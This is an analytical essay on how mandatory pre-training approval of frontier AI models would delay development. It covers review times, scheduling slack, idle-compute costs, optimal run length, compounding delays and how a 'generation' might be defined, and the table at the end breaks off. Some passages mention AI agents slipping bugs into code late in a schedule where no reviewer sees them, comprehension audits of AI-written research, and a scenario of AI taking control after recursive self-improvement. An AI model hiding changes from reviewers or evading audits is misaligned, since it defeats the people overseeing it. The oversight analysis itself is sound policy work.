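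The official time limit is longer than either case. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process that lets the government access a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

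The administration finalized the detailed testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have a deadline for deciding, or what happens if they miss it.

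Developers' own safety boards would be the most relevant comparison, since they can act before the company uses a model internally. OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, so staff have to wait for the evaluation, but OpenAI doesn't say how long it takes. There seem to be no public figures for how long any frontier developer's internal board takes to decide.

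### Boards in other fields

Research ethics boards decide whether a study on human subjects may begin, much as a review board would decide whether a training run may begin. *Time Required for Institutional Review Board Review at One Veterans Affairs Medical Center* (Hall et al., 2015) tracked about a hundred proposals at an American hospital. Those that went to the full board took a median of 131 days from submission to approval, and the slowest took almost ten months. US federal rules set no deadline for these reviews.

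Four-fifths of the extreme delays came from researchers who were slow to answer requests for changes. A frontier developer with an idle cluster would answer within hours, so 131 days is probably too pessimistic for AI. But the review itself might take longer for AI, because an ethics board usually judges familiar kinds of study under settled rules and doesn't have to run its own experiments.

US review of risky pathogen research is closer in substance, because it also requires permission before people create something dangerous. From 2017, a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services had to review proposals that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous before the department funded them. The committee had no fixed deadline, and it reviewed only a handful of projects, too few for a meaningful median. Before that, the government had stopped funding such work in October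 2014 while it decided on the rules, and it resumed only in December 2017. That three-year halt is weak evidence of how fast a working board decides, but it suggests that requiring approval before anyone has agreed on the criteria can cause long delays.

With drugs, gathering evidence and deciding on it are easy to tell apart. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. Most of that is clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides much faster. It aims to review 90% of new drugs within about twelve months of submission, or eight for priority drugs, and typical review times are close to these goals. US law nominally allows 180 days, but the applicant and the agency can agree on longer.

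Drugs that the FDA turns down at first are among the slowest to get through review. The company must fix the problem, which can mean another trial, and resubmit. The agency then allows itself another two or six months, depending on how much is new. The comparison with AI holds for this sequence of submission, refusal and resubmission, but not for the number of months. A new drug application rests on trials whose design the agency and the company have often discussed years earlier. AI has no equivalent standard for evidence, and approving a successor run would be something like approving the start of a trial.

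### Queues, changes and refusals

Suppose eight reviews in ten take 3 weeks, and the other two need changes and take 13. The mean is 5 weeks, but a developer whose cluster will be ready in 5 weeks would still lose an average of 1.6 weeks per generation. Two reviews in ten would delay it by 8 weeks, and the short reviews would not make up for this, because the developer cannot start before its cluster is ready.

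Some reviews would be slow for reasons unrelated to the model under review, such as a backlog of other developers' models. If five developers each began a run every 13 weeks, a board would receive about 20 submissions a year. A single team that needed two weeks for each would be busy for 40 weeks out of 52. If submissions arrived at random, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of a little over three weeks before the team started a review. Including the two-week review itself, the developer would wait more than five weeks on average.

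With only five developers, the formula overstates the wait somewhat, and a second team would cut the wait to a day or two. But submissions may bunch together. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). So a board would need spare capacity that sits unused much of the year.

Reviews also take longer when several bodies insist on going one after another. The White House reportedly asked both companies not to share those September models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The law didn't require approval from either body. If it had required both, and the Americans had taken their full 30 days before the British took 20 business days (28 calendar days), the two reviews would have taken 58 days, compared with 30 if they had run at the same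 time.

Because A starts with a complete submission, a board can keep its reported times low by sending files back as incomplete, even though the developer is still waiting. Measuring the full delay also requires recording the date of the first submission.

Each refusal adds a repair and another review. With a repair time R and n refusals, the total is:

time to approval = A + n × (R + A)

If each review takes four weeks and the repair takes six, a run that passes at once waits four weeks, and a run that the board refuses once waits 14. Four of the extra ten weeks come from the second review. The other six are for repairing a flaw that existed before the board found it, which a careful developer would have fixed anyway. Anthropic, for example, postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks without a board ordering it to. Repair weeks belong in R and are not evidence that reviews are slow.

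R can also grow without a clear limit. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said Anthropic could extend the postponement "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Stopping the most capable attackers from stealing a model would take far longer. Clymer and colleagues expected it to require years of concerted effort and measures well beyond those at leading companies in 2025. A board that insisted on that standard before the next run would delay the run by years, even if it read the file quickly.

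Boards under time pressure may be tempted to skip the second review, which would save a whole A but mean relying on the developer's word that a fix works. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI changed the model's safeguards against hacking requests after a problem was found, and reported that its own testers could no longer get past them with any of the serious methods they had verified. UK AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

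### Does the board have to understand the work?

A board could meet every deadline and still approve work that nobody understands. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) start from the 2024 red line on human approval and argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work. Anthropic counted Claude as leading a task if it completed most of it from a high-level request while a human supervised and approved the result, but the definition did not require the human to understand that result.

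Bodkin and colleagues also examined code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines. For changes made with AI, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level. Fewer comments could mean that the code got longer or better, so this is weak evidence about understanding. But it does show that the share of changes approved by a human can stay level while reviewers give each one less attention.

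Their proposal, from October 2026, is a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of the developer's work, such as a change to the training recipe or the conclusions of an experiment, and study it without telling the staff responsible. They then call those staff to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the staff explain the design, how the code behaves, why they made their decisions and what the results showed. They may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to answer questions. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone understands each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field as a whole can't.

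The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the developer must halt the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until it fixes the gap in understanding. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions and the withdrawal of earlier releases.

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction f of the work would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits find a failure 99% of the time. When a tenth would fail, 22 audits find one 90% of the time. When a twentieth would fail, 22 audits miss every failure about one time in three. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single badly understood component, which might be the one that matters. Auditors can improve their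 odds by picking work that looks risky.

No frontier developer has tried this. For a pilot, the paper proposes 22 audits by two full-time auditors over about three months, including two weeks to learn how the company works. The pilot would take an estimated 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting the work of setting up access. That is very little for a frontier developer, but three months is about as long as pretraining, which might take 13 weeks.

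"Meaningless" is too strong for some decisions. If the current model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, a board can refuse the next run without understanding the code. The argument is stronger when the test results look reassuring, because the board has to trust tests that AI agents may have written and run. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a person reading what the model did.

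Whether a review can be thorough without causing a long delay depends mainly on when the work begins. If one pair of auditors started 22 audits on the day of the submission, the board would wait about 13 weeks. Five pairs could finish in four to five weeks, but it is doubtful that such a small field would have ten qualified people available. Four weeks of model testing could run at the same time. With another week for the decision, A comes to five or six weeks.

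If auditors work inside the company throughout the generation, and outside evaluators test the current model as soon as it is finished, most of the evidence exists before the developer submits anything. A decision in one or two weeks then seems feasible, though this is an estimate and no board has tried it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make this arrangement easier, but neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

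Bodkin and colleagues suggest rotating auditors rather than keeping permanent ones, and not letting the developer choose them, because external auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. But each new auditor needs about two weeks of onboarding before being useful, so the rotation has to happen between submissions to avoid lengthening the review.

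## When does a review hold up the next model?

A successor run can't start until the cluster works, the data is ready and the researchers have settled the recipe. If review is required before training, the run also needs approval. The developer can work on all of these at once, so the start date depends on whichever finishes last. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. According to GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a guide mainly for auditors of US government programs, this path determines the earliest date a project can finish. A step off the path has slack, which is how late it can run without delaying the whole project.

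Suppose everything except the approval will be ready on day r. The review opens on day o and takes A, so the approval arrives on day o + A. The run starts on the later of the two dates. Without the rule it would have started on day r, so the net delay is:

D = max(r, o + A) − r = max(0, A − (r − o)) = max(0, A − S)

The slack S is the time between opening the review and having everything else ready for the run. If a four-week review opens three weeks before the run could otherwise start, S is three weeks and the review delays the run by one week. If the review opens on the planned start date, S is zero and the delay is the full four weeks.

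Speeding up the review saves time only until the review fits within the slack. With three weeks of slack, cutting the review from four weeks to three saves a week, but cutting it from three to two saves nothing, because the cluster still isn't ready. Submitting a week earlier would save the same week, probably at less expense.

S also changes when other parts of the schedule change. If the cluster in the example arrives two weeks late, the slack grows from three weeks to five and the review adds no delay. But a developer can't count on the cluster being late. Suppose it opens a four-week review four weeks before the planned start, and the cluster is equally likely to be ready two weeks early or two weeks late. The review adds two weeks of delay if the cluster is early and none if it is late, which averages to one week. To avoid delay in either case, the developer would have to open the review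 six weeks before the planned start.

GAO warns that unreasonably large slack may mean that someone has left a link out of the schedule. In AI, the omitted link could easily be the board's need for evidence. In the earlier timeline for one generation, the cluster is free for the next large run from week 13, but the test results for the newest model are not complete until week 23. If the board requires those results, the developer can't make a complete submission until ten weeks after it could have started the run. S is then minus ten weeks, and even a one-week decision delays the run by 11 weeks.

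The board could avoid most of that delay by accepting tests of the previous generation, or tests of the new model right after pretraining, though both are weaker evidence about what the successor will do. There is also no delay if the developer needs until week 24 or later to settle its recipe. But a developer that can start a large run every 13 weeks has much less slack than one that waits for each model to be finished, and the length of the review explains little of that difference.

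### What the computers and staff do meanwhile

A delay to the successor run leaves most of a developer's research free to continue. The run that produces a named model comes after a long period of research, which takes most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' spending on research computation that went to the final training runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

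OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation that year, including about $500 million on final runs. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the documents for their stock market listings: $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a 12-month period. They estimated the operations behind each released model and converted them into dollars using assumptions about rental prices and chip efficiency.

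The estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. All three figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and debugging, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

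The figure for OpenAI is also two years old. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* projected that the company would spend $9 billion on research computation in 2025, the year the final training run for its flagship model got smaller. That run's share of the spending may have fallen in 2025 and risen again since.

A yearly average also understates how many machines a held run would leave idle. If a developer spends a tenth of its yearly research computation on one three-month run, that run takes about 40% of the computation during those months. OpenAI's 9.6% covered several models, so no single run in 2024 needed that much. Still, a review that delays a large run frees a substantial part of the fleet, and the developer has to find other useful work for it.

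The staff are easier to keep busy. People who design pretraining can go on testing ideas at small scale, and others can continue post-training the current model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work during its own postponement.

The developer could also use the free computers for reinforcement learning on a model it already has. Anthropic raised this as a problem with limits on pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's argument that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. On a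 general measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. So a board that holds up pretraining may delay capabilities much less, which would reduce both the disruption to the developer's schedule and any safety benefit from the delay.

### The price of an idle week

Rental prices give a rough value for idle chips. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer chips do more work per hour and cost more to rent. The implied price of Nvidia's B300 was $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

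A much larger contract gives another estimate. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which now runs Colossus 1, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* takes this figure from SpaceX's listing documents.

| Idle capacity | Price | Cost per idle week |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, transaction price | $2.74 per chip-hour | $46 million |
| 100,000 H100s, advertised price | $3.53 per chip-hour | $59 million |
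| 100,000 B300s | $10.85 per chip-hour | $182 million |
| The capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | $288 million |

IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the SpaceX deal as roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips drawing more than 300 megawatts. The deal works out to about $7.80 per chip-hour, well above the October rental price of an H100, so either many of the chips are newer or the payments cover more than that one site. Turning the chips off would save very little, because 300 megawatts costs about $3 million a week at six cents per kilowatt-hour.

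The developer loses these sums only during the net delay D. With 100,000 H100s at the transaction price, a four-week review wastes $46 million if it opens three weeks before the start date and $184 million if it opens on that date. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, or nearly $1 billion a week.

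A developer would rarely leave the chips idle, though. If it moves them to other work, it loses only the difference in value between that work and the planned run. Suppose experiments or customer requests are worth 80% as much per chip-hour as the training run. The loss on 100,000 H100s then falls from $46 million a week to about $9 million. The 80% is an illustration, since no developer publishes such a figure, but there are signs that the real number is high. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, which suggests that buyers want more chips than they can easily get. Anthropic's head of computing said in May that the company would use the Colossus capacity to serve customers. A developer that rents so many chips for its customers can presumably find customers for its own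 training cluster.

Renting the cluster to someone else for the length of a review would be harder, because few customers would move a large workload onto a cluster they had to give back in four weeks. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic on terms that sound like what a waiting developer would want. According to SpaceX's listing documents, quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), the arrangement earns money from unused capacity "while still permitting reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed". But the deal is much longer than a review. SpaceX expects more than $40 billion from Anthropic over its term, or at least 32 months of payments at the current price.

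### How long a training run should last

Epoch AI's argument for a limit on the length of training runs gives a way to measure how much a run gains from better methods by starting later.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer with a fixed budget that must finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but starting later allows the developer to use better chips and algorithms. The developer wants to maximize effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a method that gets the same result with half the operations counts as doubling the computation.

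Let L be the length of the run in years. Let g be the yearly rate of improvement (here a rate of technical progress, not the speed-up that a new model gives to research). After a year, the same budget buys e^g times as much effective compute per day of training. A run of length L has to start L years before the deadline, so its chips and methods are worse than those at the deadline by a factor of e^(−gL). Its total effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), and the logarithm of that is:

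ln L − gL + constant

Lengthening the run raises the first term at a rate of 1/L, which shrinks as the run gets longer, and lowers the second at the constant rate g. The two rates are equal when L = 1/g, so that is the best length. If a run is longer than that, a rival that starts later with better technology will have trained the stronger model by the same date.

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated that chips improve at a rate of 0.28 a year and algorithms at 0.54. Together these rates give a g of 0.82 and a best length of 1.2 years, or about 15 months. The rate for algorithms came from a study of image recognition that had found a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that this rate was too low for language models.

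Epoch AI later repeated the calculation, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. The natural logarithms of those factors are 1.10 and 0.30, so g becomes 1.4 and the best length becomes 8.6 months, usually rounded to nine. The new estimate for algorithms accounts for almost all of the change from 15 months. That estimate is uncertain, with an interval of twofold to sixfold a year, so the interval for the best length is also wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

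Growing budgets could shorten the best run length further, because a developer that starts later has more money to spend. With the 2022 growth rates, including budget growth reduced the best length to 6.5 months. But developers can now add newly bought chips mid-run, with some engineering effort, so they can benefit from a larger budget without waiting to start. In May 2026 Epoch added a version of the 2022 calculation that allows for this, and the best length was 10.2 months.

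One objection to this argument is that developers don't seem to choose run lengths this way. In 2023, researchers compared the argument with 95 past training runs and found that the average run used chips designed two and a half years earlier. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar, which suggests many developers could have gained by training for longer. Some practitioners said they hardly thought about waiting for better chips, because new designs arrive in jumps that are hard to predict. The longest run lasted six months, which is consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest, but also with many other theories.

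Epoch replies that 1/g is an upper bound on run length, not a description of how developers plan. Many companies start runs at different times, so Sevilla and colleagues argue that the model trained with the most computation in any quarter will come from whichever company happened to start its run closest to the best length of time beforehand. Epoch accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. In its account of GPT-5, for example, Epoch says OpenAI probably chose not to spend longer on the model because of market pressure.

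That seems a fair defense of the limit, though a weak one for predicting how long the next run will last. Neither the objection nor the reply makes much difference to how far a review sets back the next model. The effect of a late start on a run depends on how fast the developer's methods are improving while it waits, not on why it chose the run's length.

### A three-week late start

Suppose a review delays a training run by three weeks (0.058 years), g is 1.4, and the run must still finish on its original date. During the delay, effective compute per day of training grows by a factor of e^(1.4 × 0.058), or about 1.08. A run planned for three months (13 weeks) has ten weeks left, which is 77% of its training time. Each day yields 8% more effective compute, so the run reaches 83% of the planned total. A nine-month run keeps 92% of its training time, and the 8% gain almost exactly makes up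 for the lost weeks.

The developer could also keep the planned length, finish three weeks late, and gain the full 8%. Or it could stop as soon as the run reaches the effective compute it originally planned. The table gives all three outcomes for runs of different lengths.

| Planned run | Same finishing date | Same length, three weeks late | Delay in reaching the planned effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
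| 8 weeks | 32% less | 8% more | 2.4 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 17% less | 8% more | 2 weeks |
| 32 weeks | 2% less | 8% more | half a week |
| 39 weeks | no change | 8% more | none |

This result is somewhat awkward for supporters of sign-off. The claim that a late start causes no lasting delay is true of nine-month runs, but a run of about three months is more plausible for a current model, and in that case the developer recovers only about one of the three weeks lost.

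The loss varies only modestly with g. If algorithms improve twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch's interval, the 13-week run loses 19% by the original date, compared with 13% if they improve sixfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress when they trained small models on the public recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, progress was a little under twofold a year, and the loss is again about 19%. They worked at a very small scale and only with public methods, so frontier developers may well have improved faster.

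Progress may also have sped up since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. These rates can't be converted directly into g, because larger runs and better methods both lower the loss. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden improvement may be a one-time catch-up in which two years of research arrived together. In any case, a 13-week run that started three weeks late would match an on-time run by the original deadline only if g reached about 4.5, which means chips and algorithms together improving more than 90-fold a year.

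A developer whose cluster is already built also can't get the full 8%, because its chips don't get faster during the wait. Only the algorithms improve, and at threefold a year they gain 6.5% in three weeks. The 13-week run then has 18% less effective compute by the original date.

The number of chips makes a bigger difference. The table assumes that the run gets the same number of chips however late it starts, but a developer can often change the order of its work. Suppose it had planned to give half its fleet to a 13-week run and the other half to experiments. While the board deliberates for three weeks, the developer gives the whole fleet to experiments. That puts the experiments ahead of schedule, so the run can have 65% of the fleet for the remaining ten weeks. Both jobs get as much chip time as originally planned and finish on the original date. The run also benefits from three more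 weeks of improvements in methods.

This works only if the run can use 30% more chips efficiently and if enough of the experiments can move forward. Some can't because researchers choose each experiment after seeing the results of the last. Even so, the saving is large compared with a 17% loss. In the extreme case, a developer that rents a small part of a large supply of chips has a strong incentive to wait and then train very briefly on a huge number of them. Sevilla and colleagues said their limit should not apply to such a developer for this reason.

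### If the design may not change

All of these gains depend on the developer being free to improve its recipe while the board deliberates. A board may not want that, because it approves a particular plan, and if the recipe changes after submission, the approval covers a run nobody reviewed.

If the rule freezes the design from submission until the run starts, a three-week delay leaves the 13-week run with 23% less effective compute by its original finish date, instead of 17% less. The nine-month run has 8% less, instead of no loss. A run that keeps its full length and finishes three weeks late gains nothing from the wait.

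A freeze also means that opening the review early can set the developer back even when the net delay, D, is zero. Suppose a four-week review opens four weeks before the cluster is ready. The run starts on time, but with methods that are four weeks old. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the run gets about 8% less effective compute than it would with an up-to-date recipe, and a 13-week run would have to continue for about another week to make up for it. The loss is smaller if the developer would have settled its recipe a week or two before the start anyway, as many presumably do.

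A board could approve limits instead of an exact recipe. The developer would state the maximum number of operations the run may use, the sources of its data, and how much of the work AI agents may do unsupervised. It could change anything else until the run began. That would preserve most of the gain. An extra 8% of effective compute is small compared with the difference between two generations, and a board could reasonably allow for it in advance.

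The harder cases are changes that hardly affect effective compute but matter for safety, such as a new set of reinforcement learning tasks or a rewritten monitoring tool. Clymer and colleagues' worry about AI agents that put bugs in code applies to late changes as much as to early ones. If developers may edit freely after submission, the last weeks before a run become the easiest time to add work that no reviewer will see. A log of every change would help if someone reads it before the run starts, but that reading has to come at the end. If the cluster is ready by then and the slack is used up, each day of reading delays the run by a day.

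## Does the delay stay fixed or add up over successive generations?

A four-week review that holds up a run delays the first generation by four weeks. If each generation has to wait for the one before it, the next review adds another four weeks, and after n generations with a net delay of D each, the developer is nD behind where it would have been without the rule.

Each generation now takes T + D instead of T, so the developer gets through generations at this fraction of its former speed:

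speed = T ÷ (T + D)

Suppose a generation takes 26 weeks and each approval adds 4. Four generations then take 120 weeks instead of 104. The speed is 26/30 of what it was, so development is about 13% slower. (It also takes 15% longer, which sounds worse but describes the same delay.)

If a generation takes time T without approval and approval adds a delay D, the slowdown is D ÷ (T + D), which stays under 10% only if T is more than nine times D. With a four-week delay, generations would have to take more than 36 weeks. The earlier timeline allowed large training runs as little as 13 weeks apart. To keep the slowdown under 10% at that pace, each approval could add no more than about ten days. A four-week delay would slow development by 24%.

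The developer falls a whole generation behind after T ÷ D generations. If T is 26 weeks and D is 4 weeks, that takes six and a half generations, or nearly four years. If T is 13 weeks and D is still 4, it takes a little over a year.

The total delay is the sum of the individual delays, whether or not they are equal. In the earlier example of a board that is usually quick, eight reviews in ten caused no delay and the other two caused delays of eight weeks each, so the developer lost 16 weeks over ten generations.

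### When the lag stays the same

The delay stays fixed if only the first run that needs approval is late. Suppose a rule takes effect just as a developer has a run ready, and the review delays that run by four weeks. If the developer then applies early enough for every later review to finish before its run is due, the total delay is still four weeks after ten generations. At 26 weeks per generation, that is about 1.5% of the 260-week schedule.

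The lag also stays fixed if outside events set the starting dates. Suppose a new data center opens every 26 weeks, each run needs the newest one, and each four-week review begins on opening day. Every run starts four weeks late, but a late run doesn't postpone the next data center, so the tenth run is still four weeks late rather than forty.

Supporters who call the delay small and fixed are assuming something like one of these two cases. Neither applies if the board requires complete test results for the newest model before it considers the next run. In the earlier timeline, that requirement turned a one-week decision into an 11-week delay. If that happened with every run, the interval between runs would grow from 13 weeks to 24, and the developer would work at just over half its former speed.

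### Fewer generations or less capability?

A developer can fall behind in generations without falling as far behind in capability. In the 26-week example, the fourth gated model arrives 16 weeks late. If research continued throughout and the board let the developer update its recipe, that model also benefits from 16 weeks of extra research.

If research didn't depend on new models at all, the developer would follow the same path in fewer, larger steps. Models would come every 30 weeks instead of every 26, so its newest model would be 15 weeks old on average instead of 13. This average lag of two weeks would not grow over successive generations.

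At the opposite extreme, if all further progress depends on research that only the next model can do, the developer loses the full 16 weeks over four generations, and the lag keeps growing with each new generation.

Frontier developers are somewhere between these extremes. According to The Straits Times, the evaluator METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But that finding covers all help from AI, and a pending approval withholds only the extra help from the newest model. The lag in capability after four generations is therefore probably between 2 and 16 weeks. Some of that lag grows with each generation, but there is no good estimate of how much.

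### Häggström's 84 days

In December 2026, Häggström applied the same multiplication to Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumed that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic could no longer stop AI from taking control of the world after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, just under three months. He cites this total as proof that the wait is far too short to protect anyone.

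His assumptions favor Anthropic. He thinks six generations may well be a gross overestimate, and three would give only 42 days. He also assumed that no progress happens during the waits, and that they build up no overhang (unused potential that would let progress jump when a wait ends). In practice, research would continue with the older model, so six waits would lose only 14 days if each new model sped research up by a fifth, or 42 if each doubled its speed. The lower figure matches Lifland's median estimate of about two weeks, although Lifland was estimating the delay to a different endpoint, the full automation of AI research.

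Amodei makes the opposite complaint, that a delay of weeks is a serious sacrifice. He called Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial" because, as Constantin quotes him, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström considers a delay twice that long almost worthless.

Amodei and Häggström can agree on the total delay but judge it differently because they compare it with different things. Amodei compares it with Anthropic's lead over its rivals. If the rivals didn't wait, 84 days could use up most of a lead of a few months. Häggström compares it with Anthropic's other options, which include abandoning the project, and three months is very little compared with abandoning it. Amodei rejects that comparison because he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

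Häggström's objection is weaker against the law Amodei proposes. On the same assumptions, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. Häggström acknowledges that Amodei wants these longer waits, but criticizes him for refusing to adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

The sum is also a better argument against a waiting period than against sign-off. A waiting period protects people only by providing time, so if nD is small, the protection is small too. A board can refuse a run, and refusing one that would have gone badly could matter more than 84 days of waiting, even if all the board's other reviews fit within the slack and add no delay.

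### What counts as a generation?

Both the cost and the benefit depend on n, and n depends on what a law treats as a new generation. The companies' own language doesn't settle this. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* quotes OpenAI as saying that "the number identifies a model's generation". By that rule, GPT-5.6 was a new generation two months after GPT-5.5. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the company's next flagship "a new generation of intelligence". Counting every new number gives two new generations in about 19 weeks, while counting only whole numbers gives one in the 56 weeks since GPT-5.

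The whole number in a model's version changes about once a year at each of the three best-known developers. Anthropic took 55 weeks to go from Claude 4 to Claude 5, and Google took 45 weeks to go from Gemini 3 to the first limited release of Gemini 4. The companies release named models far more often. Each count below is the number of days on which a company launched at least one language model under a new version name. The counts exclude models that only make images, and they are minimums because small releases are easy to miss.

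| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 9 |
| Google | 8 | 10 |

A law could require approval for each of these, but most are not new generations in any useful sense. All of Google's 11 language models in 2026 except Gemini 4 Argon were based on an earlier Gemini model. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and two adaptations of it within the next eight days.

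**A new pretraining run** is the trigger closest to the definition of a generation used so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts models this way, for example treating DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. By this method, Google's count for 2026 is one. In March 2026, OpenAI finished pretraining the model that became GPT-5.5, and its reference to "big bets across pre-training" suggests another new run for GPT-6, which would make two. Anthropic's count is harder to establish because outsiders don't know which versions of Mythos and Fable share a pretrained model. Each developer would probably need one to three approvals a year.

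This trigger misses progress made after pretraining, which probably accounted for most of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025. A board that reviewed only pretraining runs might have seen several unremarkable ones in those years and never considered the reinforcement learning that produced the gains.

A computation threshold is easier to check, but the number of approvals depends heavily on its level and changes quickly over time. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimated training computation above 10^26 operations. Epoch projected that there would be about 10 such models worldwide by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That implies about 20 new models during 2026.

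The projection was quite uncertain even for the near future, ranging from 10 models by 2027 in Epoch's conservative scenario to 80 in its aggressive one. It also covered only notable models and counted one per training run, so a law that counted every variant would require more approvals. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

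Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level would have covered at most four of its nine launches. The 10^25 threshold that Anthropic now recommends would cover more of them, but it is low enough to include GPT-4, so it would also cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

**A capability jump** is the trigger that best fits the rule's purpose, but it is also the hardest to define. Amodei's 14-day trial and his proposed law already use different thresholds. A model that only slightly beats the previous best would have to wait under the trial, but perhaps not under the law.

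Whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed approval depends on the measure a law used. OpenAI referred to the model's "step change in capabilities" when it explained the phased release, so a law that relied on the company's description would have required approval. A law that relied on the critical threshold for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework would not have, because the model did not cross it. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

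OpenAI described two of its 2026 models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, as major steps. Anthropic had up to four models that might count as new generations, namely Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A reasonable guess is therefore two to four approvals a year per developer, although an agency could require fewer if it defined a generation strictly, or more if it were cautious.

Timing is also a problem, because an approval step before the successor run comes before anyone can measure the new model. The board would have to use a forecast, or require approval for the next run whenever the current model turned out to be a large enough jump.

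The next table shows how much these choices matter when D is four weeks, taking the 2026 counts as yearly totals and assuming that each approval delays everything after it.

| Trigger | Approvals a year per developer | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
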